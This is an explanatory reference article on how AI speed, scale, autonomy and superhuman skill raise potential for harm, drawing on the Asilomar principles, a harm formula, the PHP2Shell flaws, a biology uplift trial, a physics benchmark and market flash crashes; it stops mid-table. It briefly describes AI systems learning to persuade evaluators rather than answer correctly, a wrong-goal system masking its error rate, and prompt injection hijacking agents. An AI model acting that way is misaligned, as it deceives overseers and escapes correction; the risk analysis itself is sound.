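# How AI's speed, scale and physical autonomy change the potential for harm

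## What makes an AI system able to do more harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, sometimes with a machine attached, that does work for which people would otherwise need their own intelligence, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or steering a car. Like any tool, it can cause damage through its own faults or through the intentions of the person using it. How much damage it can do depends a good deal on the job, but people who study AI risk also point to properties of the system itself. It may do a task better than a person can, act faster than anyone can respond, run in thousands of copies at once, or carry on without a person approving each step. Some systems also move things in the physical world. Developers cannot simply leave these properties out, because they are largely what makes AI worth paying for.

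### Two statements of the claim

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 contain an early version of the claim. They are 23 statements about how people should develop AI, written as part of a conference at Asilomar, California, that January. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank working on large-scale risks from new technology, held the conference, and AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers attended. It was a sequel to a conference the institute had organised in Puerto Rico in 2015 (CSER, 2017).

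According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed a long list of existing views into a draft and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. At the meeting, small groups reworked the draft, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. That is a high threshold, but it measures agreement among the people at one conference, not across the field.

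Three of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern how large the effects of AI might become. Principle 19 is that, because there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Principle 20 is that advanced AI could profoundly alter the course of life on Earth, so people should prepare for it and handle it with "commensurate care and resources". Principle 21 is that the risks of AI, especially catastrophic and existential ones, must be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

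The worry was old by then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had all raised the possibility of losing control of machines. But now a large group of working researchers had signed a common text, which the institute calls one of the earliest sets of AI governance principles. The California legislature later passed a resolution supporting all 23 principles. According to the resolution, archived as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the signatories included 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 people from government, industry and academia.

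People who signed the principles still disagreed about some of them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted number 19 as ordinary scientific caution, but it bothered him that it seemed to imply AI would very soon outdo people in every area. He worried more about lost jobs, and about a terrorist getting hold of an AI system, than about a system turning on people by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took nearly the opposite view, arguing that people working on AI safety should assume the worst case by default, as cryptographers do. The Future of Life Institute published both comments alongside the principles.

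None of the three principles explains why AI should have larger effects than other software. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* seven years later, offered an explanation. Its 25 authors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. They came from places including the US, China, the EU and the UK. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), describes the paper as the first time that so large and international a group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. Several of the authors worked at Oxford, so the press release is not an independent source, but the list of names does show a broad group.

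According to the paper, AI systems "can act faster, absorb more knowledge, and communicate at higher bandwidth" than people. Higher bandwidth means that they can exchange more information per second. Developers can also give them immense computing power and copy them by the millions. The paper also makes the general claim that "more capable AI systems have larger impacts."

The paper refers to impacts rather than harms, and it mentions cures for disease and higher living standards before it turns to the risks. It cites nothing to support either statement, although many of the figures nearby carry references. The paper is therefore good evidence of what a group of senior researchers believed in 2024. Whether they were right depends on facts about particular systems, including which of the advantages each one has. Autonomy, for instance, was still partly a forecast when the paper was written.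 It described the systems of the day as having limited autonomy, and pointed to the language model GPT-4, which others had quickly adapted to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. In February 2026, the safety report by Bengio and colleagues described a growing number of AI agents at work in the real world. These are systems that use tools and take actions towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

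### The terms

Capability means what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests or by results in use. A chatbot that can forge a convincing letter from a bank has that capability even if nobody asks for one. Propensity means how often a system does a harmful thing it is capable of. If people ask the chatbot for a forged letter a hundred times and it complies three times, it is fully capable of forging the letter and has a propensity of 3%.

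Researchers do not always separate an AI system's capabilities from its propensities. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), many evaluations report performance scores without linking them to the risk of people losing control of a system, and the evidence on capabilities and propensities is scattered and unevenly scrutinized. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues treats the two as separate conditions for such a loss of control and adds a third, that people must deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Something similar holds for smaller harms, since a forged letter has no effect until somebody sends it.

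The remaining terms mostly describe deployment, so the operator has some control over them. Speed is the number of consequential actions that one copy of a system takes per unit of time. A spam filter sorts thousands of emails in the time a secretary takes to open one envelope. Speed in this sense is different from the speed of AI progress, which journalists also write about. Scale is the number of copies that run at once and the number of people or systems that they reach. A navigation app with a mistake in its map sends every driver in the area down the same flooded road. AI in general already has a large reach. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement that grew out of an AI safety meeting in May 2026, puts the number of users now affected by AI safety incidents in the millions.

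Autonomy is how far a system acts over several steps without a person approving each one. An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for the user to approve it has little autonomy, while one that answers and files a whole inbox overnight has a lot. Physical autonomy is autonomy in a system that moves itself or other things, such as a robot lawnmower that mows while its owner is at work.

Potential for harm means the range of damage a system could cause, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is close to the usual definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. An AI system, like a dam, can have a high potential for harm even if it has never caused any.

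### Accidents, misuse and wrong goals

An AI system can cause harm by accident, when it doesn't work as its developer or user intended. For example, it might invent a court ruling that a lawyer then cites in a brief. It can also cause harm through misuse, when the system works well enough but the person using it means harm. Or it may pursue the wrong goal and competently do something nobody wanted.

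A small change can turn a helpful AI system into a harmful one. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them already known and deadly. These were only designs on a computer, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports the case as a warning.

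Well-meaning developers may still produce AI systems with wrong goals, and in the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons. The reward signal, the score by which training shapes a system, usually fails to capture everything the developers want, and the training data never covers every situation the system will later meet. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which AI systems trained on human feedback got better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, because persuasion earned the reward, but did not give right answers more often.

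Hendrycks and colleagues sort the causes of catastrophic risk somewhat differently, into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones. Their structural category covers competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Such competition is better seen as a reason people take the risk, since the damage itself still comes from an accident, misuse or a wrong goal. The boundaries between these three are not sharp. For example, a criminal can hide instructions in a web page that hijack someone else's AI agent when it reads the page, which is misuse but looks like a malfunction to the agent's owner.

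The distinction matters here because speed, scale and autonomy increase the damage in every case. A thousand copies of an AI system will repeat a bookkeeping error a thousand times, but they will just as readily carry out a fraud. Weld and Yampolskiy could disagree about which danger is more likely and still agree that these three factors make both worse.

### A simple model

A formula helps to keep the properties apart. It is this reference's own device, does not come from the literature, and has no data behind it:

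**harm before the stop = N × a × p × d × T**

| Term | Meaning | Properties that move it |
|---|---|---|
| N | copies running at once | scale |
| a | actions per copy per hour | speed; also autonomy, since a system that waits for approval goes no faster than the approver |
| p | share of actions that do harm | propensity; capability; also autonomy, since no person catches a bad action before it takes effect |
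| d | damage per harmful action | capability; physical autonomy; the setting |
| T | hours until somebody or something stops the system | autonomy |

The last term, T, is the stop time, measured from the first harmful action until the system halts. It includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide how to respond and execute that decision, and harm can accumulate throughout. Autonomy tends to lengthen detection because nobody is watching each step. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues similarly notes that failures by AI agents can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

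Greater capability pushes the terms in opposite directions. A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p for accidents. But people then trust it with larger sums and more delicate work, which raises d, and they run more copies of it, which raises N. Something like this has already happened, as the same report finds that AI systems became generally more reliable during 2025 and that companies greatly increased commercial use of them as a result. There is no such trade-off for misuse, because a more competent assistant is more useful to a fraudster.

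The damage per action also depends on where the action happens. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water. This is a nuisance in a laboratory but can be much worse in the home of a person who needs assistance. Only d differs between the two cases. The report also compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make unsafe choices because of a single software fault, which is a change in N.

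### A worked example

Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent that issues refunds. Each copy handles 60 refunds an hour. One refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, at a cost of $500, and the retailer notices and shuts the agents down after two hours.

In that time the agents issue 1,000 × 60 × 2 = 120,000 refunds. At an error rate of one in 10,000, 12 of these are harmful, and the loss is $6,000. A human clerk working at the same pace as one agent, with the same error rate, would make one such mistake about every 167 hours, or roughly once in a month of full-time work. The agents together make one every ten minutes.

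If each copy works ten times as fast, the agents issue 1.2 million refunds in two hours, 120 of them harmful, and the retailer loses $60,000. To keep the loss to $6,000, the retailer would have to stop the agents within 12 minutes or make another change, such as cutting the error rate to one in 100,000 or capping each refund at $50. Any of these would work because the loss is found by multiplying these factors together, so a tenfold fall in one cancels a tenfold rise in another.

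The risk becomes serious when several properties increase together. With ten times the speed and ten times the copies, losses mount a hundred times as fast, and the retailer has 72 seconds to respond. A person who has to read an alert, understand it and get permission to shut down the refund desk probably can't do all that in time.

### What the model leaves out

The 12 harmful refunds are an average, which can mislead because the formula treats mistakes as independent. Copies of one system can all fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier (a common-cause failure).

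It also assumes that harm ends when the system stops, but some harms spread by themselves. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 safety report that errors can pass from one AI agent to another, although they found little evidence of this in systems already in use. An older example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and keeps spreading long after someone has removed the first copy. For such harms, T has no clear end, and the total harm may grow faster than in proportion to time.

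A dollar figure also doesn't distinguish repairable damage from permanent damage. The retailer can ask for its $500 back, but a death or a leaked medical record can't be undone. A low average loss is not reassuring if one possible outcome is permanent and very large. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues include the potential for irreversible damage among the ways advanced AI far exceeds other technologies.

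The terms are also less independent than multiplying them implies. A fraudster who controls the agents can keep p low for weeks to avoid notice and then raise it suddenly, and a system with a wrong goal might conceivably behave similarly. In both cases, the past error rate would be a poor predictor of the error rate in the next hour.

The formula also leaves out benefits. In the first version of the example, the agents issued 119,988 refunds to customers who were owed the money, and a retailer deciding whether to use the agents would have to count those refunds too.

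## Doing a task better than people can

A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but winning at chess gives it no power to hurt anyone. An equally narrow program could be far more dangerous if it were good at finding weaknesses in software or predicting which molecules are poisonous. It would not need common sense or goals of its own, because the person using it can supply both.

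Superhuman skill at such a task adds to the potential for harm in three ways. The system may produce something no person had managed to produce, let a beginner do what used to take an expert, or do work so good that nobody can reliably check it. In the formula from the previous section, a new kind of attack raises d, the damage per harmful action, and errors that nobody can spot raise T, the stop time. Help for beginners increases the number of people able to start doing harm, which the formula leaves out.

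### Finding what people had missed

For several years the standard example came from drug design. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published in 2022, describes the experiment from the previous section in which a drug-design program earned rewards for toxicity. The program proposed 40,000 candidate weapons in six hours, far more than a chemist could draw by hand in that time. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known, although the training data did not contain it. Nobody made the new molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the program predicted.

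Software offers a firmer test, because an attack on a program either works or fails. The best-known recent case concerns PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, which the press calls PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server that uses PHP (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Both are rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

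The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, during an audit of PHP that OpenAI paid for. Some weeks later Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws. Constantin reports that Wiz used its own tool with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's statement, *Patch the Planet*, describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security providers to prepare protections before the flaws were announced.

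The flaws affect every version of PHP released since 2012, and people had come close to them twice, so it is not clear that AI did something beyond human ability. Calif's *php2shell* recounts that somebody reported a seemingly harmless memory problem in 2020 and that human auditors came across the same problem in 2024, but neither turned it into an attack.

Mihail Kirov, one of the 2024 auditors, describes the audit in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. Over 57 days, his team of five read line by line through the parts of PHP most directly exposed to the internet. They found a way to crash the program, suspected there was more to it, and reported it as a way to knock a server offline. When Kirov went back to the old test case in 2026, he found that modest changes to the input and a different, equally common server set-up turned his team's crash into the serious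 version. His account is first-hand and unflattering to himself, which makes it more believable. But his employer, Tolmo, sells automated security testing and stands to gain from his conclusion that the cost of looking at old code has collapsed.

So people could have found the flaws, but they had mainly lacked the time and a reason to investigate a crash fully. AI also needed help to find them. Calif had not expected to discover anything critical, because other laboratories had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Its researchers succeeded within days by asking questions based on the work of Stefan Esser, who had found a related flaw in 2004. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and the failure of the earlier AI audits supports this view.

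A case involving WordPress, the popular website software, comes closer to a superhuman feat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how an AI model found flaws and combined them into a working attack in just over ten hours, for about $25 of computing. A researcher named Kues said that nobody could have done this in ten hours without AI, and the magazine estimates that a person would need weeks or months, though no human team attempted the same job under the same conditions. Even so, the cases support a claim almost as worrying as superhuman ability, which is that a weakness anyone can find for $25 is more dangerous than an equally severe one that only a rare expert with months to spare could find.

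The PHP flaws did much less damage than many people feared. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that word of them leaked before the fixes were ready, and Tolmo dates the leak to the day before the release. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that the secrecy largely held. Both accounts could be true if the secret held for most of the two months and leaked at the very end. British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline before the fixes arrived.

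Reports of the attacks also differ. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and describes "mass activity" soon after the release. But on 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed attacks but no mass exploitation. The activity was probably mostly failed attempts. Whittaker, who admits to having expected a wave of break-ins, credits both the coordinated release of the fixes and luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small amount of damage doesn't settle that question, because the people who found the flaws first had spent two months preparing, and attackers who had found them first would have given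 no warning.

### Helping novices do expert work

Few people have the expertise to do great harm, and most of them do not want to. An AI system that gave beginners the same skills would increase the number of people able to cause harm, probably including some with worse intentions. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. A chatbot that only repeats what is in a library book therefore gives no uplift to someone who has the book.

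Much of the research concerns biology, where one person able to make a dangerous virus could do far more damage than their resources would suggest. Questions on a screen are the cheapest way to study this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind ("in silico" means on a computer, and an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Both groups were small, and none of the tasks involved laboratory work.

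According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI models, working on their own, outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning experiments and troubleshooting them. If those tests measured everything that matters, a novice with a chatbot should come close to an expert. Hong and colleagues tested whether this holds when the novice has to do the work by hand.

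The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

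The trial had five tasks, starting with using a pipette. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus here was one that researchers use as a carrier in gene therapy. The main question, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three.

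| Result | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | P = 0.759 |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Same task, only those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The trial found no sign of uplift on the main question, but only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

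After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. More participants reached the step with AI than without it at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The benefit is probably real but modest. An analysis chosen after a trial deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand, although several versions of the model gave similar results.

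The chat records help explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had no way of noticing these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what a person's hands should be doing. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

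Even at the top of the estimated range, most novices would fail. If about 7 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, 2.6 times as many would be about 17 in 100. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people try, which a trial can't measure. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They already have the practical skills that most of the students lacked, so good advice on the remaining steps might help them more.

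### Checking work better than one's own

People usually guard against a machine's mistakes by having a competent person check its work. This gets harder once the machine is more competent than the person checking. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they tested AI systems on theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*.

Specialists contributed 50 problems from current research whose answers nobody had published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and people in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Each answer, usually a number, was hard to guess and easy to compare with the specialist's own. The AI systems tested could search the web and write programs but got no hints. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly for a total of $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem.

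Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers as wrong. They then rechecked those answers with the specialists who had supplied the problems. In every case the specialist's solution contained a subtle error, and once the specialists had corrected it, Astra's answer turned out to be right. The specialists were working on problems they had chosen in their own fields, which is about as favourable as conditions for a human reviewer get.

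When an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it, review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the system gets 2% of its calculations wrong, a human expert gets 6% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert independently repeats 1,000 of the system's calculations and uses their own answer wherever the two disagree. This corrects about 19 of the system's 20 errors but replaces about 59 right answers with wrong ones, so the number of errors triples, from about 20 to about 60. The review also takes up to a thousand days of the expert's time, while the system's calculations cost about $2,300 at Astra's rate.

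The expert would do better to treat each disagreement as a reason to look again, as Chandra and colleagues did. Human review is then still useful, because two people or systems that make different mistakes can catch each other's. But it takes longer, and someone has to be able to tell who is right. No single physicist could do this for the whole collection, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

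Reading the system's reasoning is quicker than repeating the work, but the best systems' remaining mistakes are hard to see. Two of the weaker models in the test applied formulas for a five-dimensional space to a four-dimensional problem, which a specialist would notice. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler errors. In one, it took its starting data from a relevant paper when the question had specified different data, so anyone who checked the answer against the paper would have found that everything matched. As systems improve, a reviewer has to read more correct work to find each error, and most people pay less attention when errors are rare.

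The test had limits, because Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once and graded only final answers. This grading would not reveal a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. They also could not rule out that some answers had leaked, since a few of the specialists had used AI to prepare their solutions. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly rejected two as impossible. The questions were well defined, but Chandra and colleagues find that current systems have poor taste in choosing problems and are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. A physicist who can't improve on a system's calculation may therefore still be the best judge of whether it was worth doing.

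Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Security researchers can run an attack on a test server to see whether it works, and mathematicians can have a computer verify a proof line by line. The problem is worst when no such test exists and people can judge the work only by how good it looks, as with a long-term investment plan or a diagnosis that nobody will confirm for years. In the experiment described in the previous section, training rewarded work that looked good, and the AI systems learned to persuade their evaluators without becoming more accurate. A deliberate error would be even harder to find than an accidental one.

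### What cheap knowledge does not buy

Knowing how to do something harmful is often not enough to do it. A recipe for a nerve agent is little use to someone who can't obtain the ingredients or handle them safely. About 94% of the participants in the biology trial failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to use it openly. Someone planning an attack would also have to find the money, buy the equipment and avoid attracting attention before the first experiment.

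In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much such practical barriers still held people back. They noted that several companies had added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out in the same month as the report, reduced the uncertainty about these barriers for one kind of work and one generation of models. Earlier hands-on studies had been brief or had involved ten people or fewer.

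That generation of models is now more than a year old, so the trial shows which obstacles exist better than it shows how large they are today. The wrong DNA sequences, for example, were failures of knowledge and calculation, and the physics results suggest that newer models make far fewer errors of that sort. The improvement may not carry over to biology, but it would be unwise to assume it won't. However, a better chatbot can do only so much about clumsy hands and contaminated cells. If the trial were repeated with current models, the uplift might well be larger, but most of the novices might still fail to produce a virus.

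In software, much less holds people back once they have the knowledge. The finished product is text, and using it takes only a computer and an internet connection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that brokers pay up to $500,000 for a previously unknown way of taking over WordPress, which gives some idea of how scarce the skill was before a model could supply it for $25. The safety report appeared in February 2026, eight months before the PHP flaws became public, so its picture of what AI can find in widely used software is out of date.

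Attackers still need targets they can reach. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack that the Israeli security company Dream observed on 25 October. Dream suspects a group linked to China and found signs of AI assistance, including an AI coding tool on the attackers' machines and nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that AI had helped write them. The attackers began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. About 5,000 responded with their software version. Narrowing the list to four countries and to vulnerable versions left 240, and the attackers took full control of 25.

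Some of that narrowing was the attackers' choice, since they were interested only in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attack also took skill, because they had written their own version of it for one make of firewall and combined it with a second, older flaw. Whittaker similarly argues that the difficulty of exploiting the PHP flaws in general probably held most attackers back. But 25 servers were enough to do serious damage. Three of them belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and from there the attackers stole login details.

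## Acting faster than people can respond

Speed adds to the potential for harm only when a system's actions take effect before anyone can intervene. A calculator is far faster than an accountant, but its speed is harmless because nothing happens until the accountant has looked at the answer. Whether anyone can intervene in time depends as much on the people and alarms around the system as on the system itself.

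### Detection, decision and execution

The stop time consists of detection, decision and execution. Detection ends when a person notices a problem or an alarm goes off. Decision ends when someone knows what to do and has permission to do it. Execution takes a moment if there is an off switch and much longer if the system runs on thousands of separate machines.

A fast system can do less harm than a slow one if it is stopped sooner. If a billing program sends one wrong invoice an hour and an auditor discovers this after a year, it will have sent 8,760. A trading program that sends 1,000 wrong orders a second, but has a cut-out that stops it after two seconds, will have sent 2,000.

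AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* describes the worry that AI could endanger humanity by making events too fast for people to control. It compares the problem to stopping a car. A driver who takes one second to react at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres before touching the brake, and even perfect brakes would not shorten that distance. Similarly, an off switch reduces only the time it takes to shut a system down. If an operator needs 40 minutes to notice a fault, 19 to decide what to do and one to shut the system down, an instant off switch cuts the total from 60 minutes to 59.

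Stock markets are a good place to study this because trading programs have outpaced people for about two decades and exchanges record every trade. Most of the programs in the cases below followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense, but the effect of the stop time doesn't depend on how a program makes decisions.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then its largest fall within a day. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent nearly five months investigating. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects what they published.

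According to their final report, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, as a fairly ordinary protection against falling prices. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. Traders were already nervous that day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

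High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They did not want to keep the contracts, so their programs soon started selling them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster because it set its pace by volume. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

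At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that shut down when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. So many firms had stopped trading that some orders were filled at placeholder prices nobody had expected to be used, and shares in well-known companies sold for a cent or for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from their levels moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

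Everyone could see prices falling, but it was hard to tell within a minute or two whether the fall reflected real news. Each firm that switched off its programs acted sensibly for itself by stopping quickly, but together these decisions removed the buyers the market needed.

The cause of mini flash crashes is still in dispute. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) lists a shortage of willing buyers, market manipulation and mistyped orders among the explanations researchers have proposed.

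### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated it for a new trading scheme that started that morning. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician copied the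 new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without any check on when to stop. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position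 came from.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost immediately but spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the program after five minutes and looking for the fault afterwards would have limited the loss to about $51 million. An automatic limit would have reduced the loss much further. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

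The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had already made a less costly error in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not consider whether others could fail in similar ways.

### Price jumps that last less than a second

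In both of those cases people had at least a few minutes to respond. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) looked for price jumps that left people no time to respond. It searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

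Most people need about a second to notice a signal and react, and a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that price jumps lasting longer than a second followed a regular statistical pattern, in which bigger jumps were rarer by a predictable amount. The pattern broke down when they included shorter jumps, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes. They inferred that a market enters an "all-machine phase" below human reaction time, in which it behaves differently and more violently.

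They also offered a mathematical model to explain why. Each trader in the model looks at the last *m* price movements and chooses one of 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has time to consider only a few movements, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs will average more than 60 per strategy, and those sharing a strategy will buy or sell together. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies and most traders act alone. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market, but roughly with the square root of that number in the uncrowded one, because independent decisions partly cancel out. A hundred times as many traders would then make the swings about ten times larger instead of a hundred times.

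The match with human reaction times is striking but indirect evidence, because the data did not identify who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that choosing between them might require data that did.

Braun and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that a single order to sell immediately at any available price can cause a price jump. Suppose buyers are offering $99.90 for 100 shares, $99.50 for the next 100 and $99.00 for the 100 after that. Someone who sells 300 shares at once pushes the price down to $99.00 within milliseconds, even if that person took hours to decide to sell. Because one large order can fill many small ones, it can easily produce ten trades in a row.

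To test this, Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 jumps in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward jumps, one order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the upward jumps, one order alone met the 0.8% criterion for a jump. They concluded that most of the jumps were not primarily due to high-frequency trading. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because programs can also send large orders. Their data were also accurate only to the second, so they had to assume that the trades within each second were evenly spaced.

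Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr repeated the analysis in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), using much more precise data for 100 heavily traded shares. They found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump, and that larger price moves went with lower trading volumes. Both are signs of thin liquidity, a shortage of people or programs willing to trade near the current price. Traders can cause such a shortage by cancelling orders, whether they are people or programs.

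| Study | Shares and period | Jumps | Jumps per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
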